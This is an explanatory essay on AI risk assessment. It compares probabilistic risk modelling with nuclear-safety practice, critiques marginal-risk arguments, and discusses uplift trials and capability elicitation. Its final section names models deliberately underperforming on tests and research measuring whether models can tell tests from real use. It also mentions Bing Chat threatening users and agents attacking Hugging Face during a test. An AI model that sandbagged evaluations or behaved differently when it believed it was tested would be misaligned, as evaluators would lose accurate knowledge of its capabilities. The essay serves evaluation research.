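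Numerical predictions make mistakes easier to find. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a prediction of a "significant" increase in harm is hard to falsify. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely move, people can see that it failed and look for the faulty step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) adds that a developer relying on capability thresholds cannot show how much its safeguards reduce risk, because it hasn't measured the risk. Both papers come mainly from SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation.

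Using probabilities still requires someone to decide how much risk is too much, but it makes that cut-off explicit. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. If an aircraft maker objects, everyone can tell whether it is disputing the limit or the evidence about its aircraft.

### The maximum credible accident

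Nuclear engineers had this argument half a century ago. Under the siting rules that the US Atomic Energy Commission adopted in 1962, a company that wanted to build a reactor had to assume a release of radioactivity at least as harmful as that from any accident considered credible, and show that people outside the site would not receive more than a fixed dose. Engineers called the assumed event the "maximum credible accident", and later used the related term "design-basis accident" for the events a plant must be able to withstand.

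The method helped engineers, who can design a plant to survive a specified accident but not an unspecified one. Touzet and colleagues describe a typical case, in which the cooling system suddenly breaks open at the same time as the worst single failure of a safety system. The design passes if the emergency cooling can still protect the core, and nobody has to estimate a probability.

But the result depended on which accidents people counted as credible. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer criticised this way of regulating as arbitrary, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. He proposed analysing a range of accidents, each with its own probability and consequences, and drew a limit on a graph that required larger releases of radioactivity to be less probable. A very bad accident was tolerable if it was rare enough, so the limit did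 not require anyone to call an accident incredible.

Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely, but until the late 1960s engineers had neither the data nor an accepted method to prove it. The Commission then recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who proposed to calculate the probabilities of many chains of component failures and add them up. According to the American Nuclear Society, Stephen Hanauer, one of the Commission's safety advisers, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

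The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over reactor safety by the time the work was finished, and it published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as an emergency pump that doesn't run, and traces it back to its causes. An "and" gate joins causes that must all occur, and an "or" gate joins causes that are each enough to produce the failure. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree. Following every branch produces a very large number of accident sequences, including combinations of minor failures that nobody would choose as a worst case.

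An outside review concluded in 1978 that the study greatly understated its uncertainties, and critics attacked the study so fiercely that the NRC disavowed its executive summary. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted.

The accident began with a small leak, after which equipment failures and human errors made each other worse, whereas the standard design case was a large, sudden break with one further failure. Touzet and colleagues argue that such sequences had been hard to predict with the older analysis, but that the new methods were well suited to modelling them. The accident restored the study's reputation. It is good evidence that a plant can pass a test against the worst credible accident and still be vulnerable to a run of ordinary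 failures, but much weaker evidence for the study's estimated frequencies, because one accident could not show that they were right.

Nuclear regulators now use both methods. Analysts estimate how often a reactor core would be damaged, how likely radioactivity would be to escape, and how it would affect people nearby, but plants must also pass the older design-basis tests. Regulators also still use the word "credible". The NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* calls accidents that damage the fuel's metal casing "low-frequency, but credible, events", and gives this as the reason every plant's safety analysis includes a hypothetical accident with a large release.

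Probabilities have not ended the arguments about nuclear safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) complained that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plant owners to calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations. The group found the results overly optimistic, partly because they covered damage to the reactor core but not to the used fuel in storage pools.

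Touzet and colleagues report that the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, does not accept probabilistic assessments for certifying a submarine, because nobody can verify them. It requires evidence from observation, measurement or testing. Engineers use probabilities selectively for new technology that has no record of such evidence, such as lithium-ion batteries. AI developers mostly lack such a record too, but the Navy uses these estimates only to inform the design and still requires the other evidence for certification.

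### Four steps and twenty attempts

Take the earlier attack on a payment system, reduced to four steps with invented probabilities. The criminals must get the use of a capable AI model (0.5), find a usable flaw in the supplier's software (0.4), take over the live network unnoticed (0.3) and defeat the banks' backup arrangements (0.2). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance that a single attempt works is their product:

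0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012, or 1.2%

A fault tree could supply the last figure. Suppose the backups fail if the stand-in system doesn't start (probability 0.12) or if staff switch to it too late (0.09), and that these two failures are independent. Adding the probabilities would double-count the cases where both failures happen, so the analyst subtracts their product: 0.12 + 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.20.

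If criminals make 20 independent attempts in a year, each with a 1.2% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.988^20, or about 79%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 21%. If AI doubles the chance of success at the third step, from 0.3 to 0.6, each attempt has a 2.4% chance and the yearly figure rises to about 38%. The yearly figure would rise by about the same amount if AI left every step unchanged but made attacks cheap enough for criminals to make 40 attempts instead of 20. A test of the model's hacking skill would be relevant to the first change but could miss the second.

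These yearly figures depend heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that all the banks use the same backup service, which has a 0.2 chance of containing a serious design fault, and that the last step always succeeds if the fault exists and always fails otherwise. One attempt still has a 1.2% chance of success, but repeated attempts help the criminals much less, because there is a 0.8 chance that no attempt can succeed.

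| Assumption about the 20 attempts | Chance of at least one success | The same after AI doubles the third step |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 21% | 38% |
| One backup service decides the last step for all of them | 14% | 18% |
| The same circumstances decide every step for all of them | 1.2% | 2.4% |

In the second row, the chance cannot exceed 20%, however many attempts the criminals make. The shared service also changes which precaution works best. If the attempts are independent, halving the probability of any one step reduces the yearly chance from 21% to 11%. With the shared service, halving the probability of a design fault reduces the yearly chance from 14% to 7%, but halving the probability of the third step reduces it only to 9%.

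The average number of successful attacks per year is the same in all three rows, 0.24 before the AI improvement and 0.48 after it, but the successes cluster differently. If the shared service has the fault, the criminals can expect 1.2 successes that year. An assessor who reports only the average yearly harm would miss this clustering, which would matter a great deal to a regulator worried about a collapse of confidence in the banks.

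Dependence between attempts can also raise the risk. Touzet and colleagues cite phishing, where attackers learn from their first hundred failures before trying again. If the criminals in the example made ten attempts at 1.2% and learned enough to make ten more at 2.4%, the yearly chance of success would be about 30%, compared with 21% if all twenty attempts were at 1.2%.

### Where the numbers come from

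The probability that a criminal with a particular AI model will take over a network unnoticed has to be estimated. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues try to estimate such probabilities for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They calculate the expected yearly damage from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success.

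They chose the nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic ones, and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. They therefore made a credible-or-not decision before they estimated anything. This is hard to avoid because nobody can model every combination, but the final estimates cover only the scenarios they kept.

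Next, they divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. They generally left out a tactic if failing at it would not clearly stop the attack. They then estimated each scenario's risk without useful AI, drawing on incident reports, case studies and data from police and security companies. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so data on success rates was scarce.

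To connect the scenarios to AI, they used two sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how likely attackers would be to complete a given step in a scenario if they had a model that could solve every task up to a certain point in the ranking. An earlier paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), defends this reliance on expert judgement by pointing out that the NRC uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear plants.

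Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. This took so much work that the experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 sets of estimates from each of them. To estimate the effect of AI in the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

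The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the final estimate is, provided the experts' ranges are sound.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than without it. The researchers had selected scenarios in which they expected AI to help, which makes this result less informative. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. Murray and colleagues think it fell partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to cause friction, and partly because those experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which is unrelated to AI's effect on crime.

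For the ransomware scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, their probabilities for individual steps differed by less than 6% on average. But the human experts' estimates sometimes implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates did. The two groups disagreed mainly about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage, so a better test of hacking ability would do little to resolve the disagreement.

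The study assumes that attackers get past the AI model's safeguards and that defenders don't adapt, which biases its estimates upward. It also omits wholly new kinds of attack and probably captures rare, enormous losses badly, which biases them downward. The estimates don't include the chance that the risk model itself is wrong, which is the second term in Ord and colleagues' formula. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help defenders compare risks and set priorities.

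### Bands instead of exact figures

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) deal with the lack of data by asking assessors for less precision. Assessors first look for hazards connected with the system's capabilities, knowledge and opportunities for action. They trace pathways forward from the system to society and backward from possible harms. Then they assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, with neighbouring bands roughly a factor of ten apart, and record their evidence and assumptions. A software tool combines the results into a report card.

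They suggest estimating likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. This is much coarser than a step-by-step model, but it needs far fewer estimates.

Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why the nuclear method does not transfer easily to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. Modern AI models can't be broken down this way, and a capable model may fail in ways nobody anticipated. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

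Probability ranges reflect uncertainty better than single estimates do, but the uncertainty compounds when the probabilities are multiplied. If each of the three probabilities has a tenfold range, the highest possible product is 1,000 times the lowest. An assessor can still use such a result to distinguish a serious risk from a negligible one, but often cannot tell whether a risk is above or below a particular limit.

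### What developers publish

Developers have adopted little of this in their public policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of twelve companies, also from SaferAI, gives Meta 41% and xAI 31% for risk modelling. The other ten score between 4% and 29%. Meta earned its score mainly for its threat scenarios, and xAI for setting out five steps by which someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon.

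None of the companies publishes probability or severity scores for its risk models, or states the risk it would accept as a combination of the two. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm in numbers but doesn't say what chance of it would be too high. Nvidia has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but doesn't seem to apply it to specific scenarios.

SaferAI promotes risk modelling, so it is not a neutral judge. It also measures a young industry against the practices of much older ones, and it looked only at the policies, so a company with good internal models could score badly. But the absence of any published probability doesn't depend on how strictly the reviewers marked.

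Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which regulators require developers to model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. The Union of Concerned Scientists' complaint about nuclear plants suggests that regulators would also need minimum standards for the calculations. Otherwise a developer could meet the limits by choosing convenient assumptions.

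### How far to trust the estimates

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on probability estimates of human extinction from AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) considers three ways to justify such an estimate. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but there is no comparable theory of AI catastrophe. The third is personal judgement, which they consider a guess expressed as a number. They also doubt that a good forecasting record helps much, because it is based on fairly ordinary events and is little evidence of skill at predicting very rare ones.

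In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, estimated near-term developments and the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction caused by AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Long discussions between the groups did little to close the gap.

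By 2025 the Institute could check many of the near-term forecasts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July. Both groups had also underestimated AI progress on other tests. Participants' accuracy on the near-term questions had no clear relation to their estimates of long-run risk, so the Institute could not use accuracy to decide which group to believe about extinction.

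These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about precision, but they don't suggest that the true risk is low. When the forecasters were wrong about AI's abilities, they mostly underestimated them, although harm also depends on other factors.

In a smaller check on expert judgement, the cyber study by Murray and colleagues tested whether experts reported more uncertainty when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave an estimate for AI-assisted attackers that was only a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown that the experts were right, because the whole group could be wrong. The nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring, because experts on reactors can draw on component tests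 and operating records, while no data linked scores on hacking puzzles to the success of real criminals.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against some estimates than others. Ransomware gangs attack companies every year, so analysts have a rough baseline and can compare their predictions with new losses. No such check exists for estimates like the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, which he calculated by multiplying a series of conditional probabilities.

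### The same guesses without the numbers

Supporters of risk models reply that people who refuse to state a probability still rely on one. OpenAI could not have judged Astra's safeguards sufficient without some idea of how often attackers would get past them and what they would do next. Writing the guess down as 0.3 lets a colleague ask why it isn't 0.1, even though it adds no knowledge. Comparing numbers in the ransomware scenario showed that the main disagreement was about attackers and damage, which nobody would have noticed if both groups had simply called the risk "significant".

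The reply is convincing against anyone who thinks that calling a route "credible" avoids guesswork, but less so against Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that governments must act under uncertainty and recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. For example, the Bank of England did not need a probability to tell firms to fix their software faster.

Publishing a number can also do harm. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. The *Reactor Safety Study* illustrates this, since the NRC disavowed its summary, which far more people would read than the technical volumes.

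Whether an uncertain number is useful depends on the decision. If experts in the payments example can say only that the third step has a probability between 0.1 and 0.6, then with 20 independent attempts, the yearly chance of a successful attack is between about 8% and 38%. A regulator whose limit is 5% can act at once, because the whole range is above it. With a limit of 20%, the regulator cannot tell whether the risk is too high, but knows to investigate the third step.

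## The view that only demonstrated additional harm should count

A regulator who finds the probability estimates too uncertain can instead ask for concrete evidence that the model makes anything worse. On this view, a capability is a risk only to the extent that someone can show it adds to the harm people could already do with other tools, given existing defences.

The stricter version of this view requires that the extra harm has already happened. The looser version requires only showing that would-be attackers do better with the model than without it, which a controlled experiment can sometimes do. Most researchers who defend the view hold the looser version.

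### The steps of a marginal risk analysis

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give the most detailed method. They are concerned with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
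3. Describe the defences that exist already, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the answers to steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They try the method on two kinds of misuse and reach opposite conclusions. The first is the use of automated tools to find software flaws. Attackers were doing this long before language models, and defenders could run the same tools on their own systems first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models, and judged the marginal risk low.

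The second is making sexual images of real people without their consent. Photo-editing software had allowed this for years, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images. But open models let people with no expertise produce images of a specific person, often on an ordinary laptop or phone, and victims had already been harmed. They found a considerable marginal risk here and no easy defence. So using the method doesn't automatically mean dismissing risks, as some of its critics suspect it does.

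Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies of misuse against their steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They add that an incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't show on its own that open models have made society less safe.

The 2024 finding on software flaws quickly became dated. It depended on the balance between attackers and defenders not changing dramatically as models improved. Two and a half years later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Astra is not an open model, and defenders can use it too, so the rating doesn't prove that the marginal risk of open models is now high. But anyone citing the 2024 finding should first redo the analysis.

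Kapoor and colleagues concede two larger limits. The method can't be used to weigh risks against benefits, so it doesn't settle whether to release a model. It also leaves out "unknown unknowns", because an analyst has to name a threat at step 1.

### Slow effects and costly precautions

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of extinction probabilities, make the wider argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies must build products with it and people must reorganise their work around those products. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings.

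AI is adopted even more slowly in high-stakes uses. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that test scores routinely overstate how well AI works in practice.

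Proponents of this view would put the main defences against misuse outside the model. A fraudster's AI system might collect personal details from social media and write a persuasive email, and neither task is malicious in itself. A model asked to write the email can't distinguish a marketing request from a fraudulent one, but email filters and browser warnings can stop the attack whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on the purchase of materials and the screening of orders.

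They object that restricting the models themselves concentrates AI in a few companies, so that a flaw in one model affects everyone who relies on it, and that it can take useful tools away from defenders. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help settle it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The comparison supports their view less than they suggest, because a speculative risk in this sense can be large, and they have themselves argued that AI has no theory like the one astronomers use.

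In May 2026 the two returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and so in need of more justification, the more it restricts people based on anticipated harm, burdens companies other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Their cautionary example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

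The later essay also concedes that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. The argument about slow effects therefore applies to jobs and to accidents in hospitals, but hardly at all to criminals. It also does not cover harm before deployment, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the original essay, adds that effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies, but accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct anyway.

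Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restrictions gain little time. They want governments to use that time to make places such as schools, hospitals and power grids better able to withstand and recover from harm, but they admit that the US government's record on this is poor. Someone who accepts their account of the drawbacks of restriction could still want a few months' delay if hospitals aren't yet prepared.

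### A trial with 153 novices

Biological weapons are an obvious test case for the demand for demonstrated uplift, because developers have strengthened safeguards there without proof that their models help novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment on whether AI provides such help. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five harmless tasks that together represent the skills needed to make a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

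The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Press reports described this as no significant uplift, which is correct but easy to misread. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

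So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from the 6.6% they saw without AI to about 12%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect nearly two times in three.

After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers decided to pool all five tasks in a statistical model. The model estimates that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is right. It also gives an 86% chance that AI helped at all. People with AI got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a higher share of people with AI than without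 it completed the step.

This is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not make novices five or ten times as successful at a typical laboratory task, but it does not rule out a doubling or no effect at all. A developer that had to rule out a doubling would therefore add safeguards, while one that waited for demonstrated uplift would not.

The participants' difficulties may explain why the models helped only modestly. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Novices can't easily spot such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

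Results on a written virology test support the same conclusion. According to the same article, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models working alone 55% to 61%. The novices got much less help from the models than the models could have provided. That gap could shrink as people get better at using AI or as companies build tools that are easier to use, even if the models stay the same.

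The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues provided a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. But they barred participants from getting human help or studying outside the sessions, and a determined attacker would do both. The researchers warn that the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The results also provide no evidence about people who already have laboratory training.

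AI helps novices far more when the work is on a computer. Zhang and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe novices with access as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed, and for novices it still cites the trial of mid-2025 models.

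### The choice of baseline

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, so it depends on which baseline the assessor chooses. OpenAI's "net new" criterion uses the tools available in 2021 as an example. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet after removing even the AI summaries from search results, so their baseline is no longer the internet most people use. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with older technology, closed models or any other relevant reference point.

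These choices can greatly change the result. As an invented example, suppose that 5.5% of attempts at some harmful task succeed with a new model.

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Added by the new model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 1% | 4.5 points | How much has AI changed the risk overall? |
| Free tools available today | 4% | 1.5 points | What would this model add for someone without access to the best systems? |
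| A rival's best model | 5% | 0.5 points | What would change if only this developer held back? |

Added risk can be measured against several baselines, and none of them is wrong, but a developer that reports only the increase over the best previous model will almost always look harmless. If each of ten successive releases raises the success rate of harmful attempts by a tenth of its previous level, every developer can truthfully claim a small marginal risk, even though attempts end up succeeding about 2.6 times as often as at the start.

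*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that accepting marginal risk as a standard justifies unacceptable risk-taking. One reader replied that there are only three to ten leading developers, so the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. But the difference can be larger when the risks overlap. If three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing the same catastrophe, the total risk is 87.5%. If one stops, the risk falls only to 75%, so each can claim to add 12.5 percentage points, or a seventh of the total.

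A company deciding alone can fairly compare its model with rivals' models, since holding its own back achieves little if people can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But its rivals can make the same argument about the company's model. A government that can bind all of them has no reason to accept this argument from any of them, and should use a fixed baseline.

Company policies allow developers to take rivals' releases into account. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That last condition is itself a test of added risk, and the rival's release makes it easier to meet. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise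 to hold back unsafe models for a similar reason. Meta's original test, whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, had the same weakness, because a capability that a rival already offers is not unique.

Publishing results against both a fixed and a current baseline would expose the drift with little extra work. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison on release day doesn't establish how much harm will follow, because people can later retrain an open model and weaken its protections. It proposes explicit triggers for repeating the comparison.

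### Evidence that arrives too late

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the most direct case against the demand for evidence. They value evidence, but think the existing evidence is biased and that waiting for more can prevent anyone from collecting it.

Part of the bias comes from companies choosing what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and there is no record of an unprecedented harm until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had flown nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

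Casper and colleagues also find the demand for evidence suspicious in light of history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They compare this with a 2024 letter from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who opposed the Californian AI safety bill SB 1047 partly because they thought its emphasis on hypothetical risks was misplaced.

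Their main argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as releasing a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing knowledge.

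They argue that voluntary disclosure won't fill the gap, because companies have an incentive not to write dangers down. They quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault can end up in front of a jury. A legislature that won't require documentation until it sees documented danger may therefore wait a long time. They recommend 15 evidence-seeking measures and counted nine fully in place in the European Union and one in the United States in February 2025.

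This argument is convincing about process rules, but the history supports it less well, since the people who raised the alarm about tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be right. In Kapoor and Narayanan's example, encryption, the alarm led to restrictions that the government later abandoned. Both sides can cite precedents, but neither has counted how often early warnings about new technologies prove correct.

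Casper and colleagues also reveal that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article led by Bommasani, did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. That is a good reason to read the article sceptically, but it does not answer the article's argument. The article calls for a high standard of evidence only where policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", and Casper and colleagues concede nearly the same about substantive rules.

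### What the sceptics accept

Narayanan and Kapoor have largely accepted the case for process rules. *AI as Normal Technology* calls for "evidence-seeking policies" and says any AI policy should be judged partly by whether it helps gather evidence. The measures it supports include transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. California followed a similar course. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence, and a year later signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

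The sceptics expect better evidence to show that some claims of danger are exaggerated and to confirm others. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out on their blog that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They asked independent evaluators to run long, realistic tests of this kind.

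Both sides can also support spending on research and defence before anyone has shown harm. In November 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Disagreement remains over substantive rules for irreversible harms. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on resilience and reserve restrictions for cases with a stronger justification. In biology, evidence before a disaster has to come from harmless substitutes, and trials of this kind are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. A developer that wants to apply the result to a newer model has to guess how much has changed since the trial.

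## Can tests show that a capability is absent or out of reach?

Even in trials of the newest models, a failed task shows only that the model failed on that occasion, with those instructions, tools and amount of computation. The model's score is a lower bound on its ability, as Collman and colleagues pointed out, but ruling out a capability requires an upper bound.

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempt "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and the model failed. AISI cautioned that the model was not necessarily bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on parts of the exercise that involved ordinary IT systems. A newer version later completed the attack in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

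### What an upper bound requires

A failed test becomes good evidence of inability only with some extra premises:

- The elicitation was strong, so the testers got about as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could.
- The test was easier than the harm, so anyone who could cause the harm could also pass the test.
- The model did not underperform on purpose.
- The result leaves a margin for better tools and methods, and for better models if the assessment covers future ones.

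Inability arguments, such as the one Google DeepMind makes, depend on all of these. An inability argument is a case that a system is safe because it lacks a capability the harm requires.

Realistic tests are good for showing that a danger exists, but easier tests are often better for ruling it out. If a model can't exploit a known flaw in an undefended program, it is very unlikely to take over a bank's network. Failure to take over a simulated network is weaker evidence, because the model might still complete most of the steps and a human attacker could do the rest.

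Testers also need enough attempts. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, ten independent attempts will all fail about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), but someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. Ten failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 26%. Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 failures in a row.

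### How much elicitation adds

Only seven of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 covered efforts to bring out a model's full capabilities in testing. Recent measurements suggest that this is a serious omission in the other five, although the gains from such efforts vary widely between tasks and models.

Prompting takes the least effort of any method, but a prompt that works for one model may not work for another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell a test from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some questions that worked well for one model did little better than guessing on others. Using the same questions for every model understated this ability by up to 0.08.

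Tools can make a larger difference. Testers usually run a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work on a task. METR summarises the results as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2025, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's scaffold, but at less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The two sets of tasks were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model doesn't always perform best in its developer's own product. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of three scaffolds on five models, warns that published scores don't separate a model's ability from the effect of its scaffold.

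The best recent evidence is about computation at run time, which testers count in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five public tests.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
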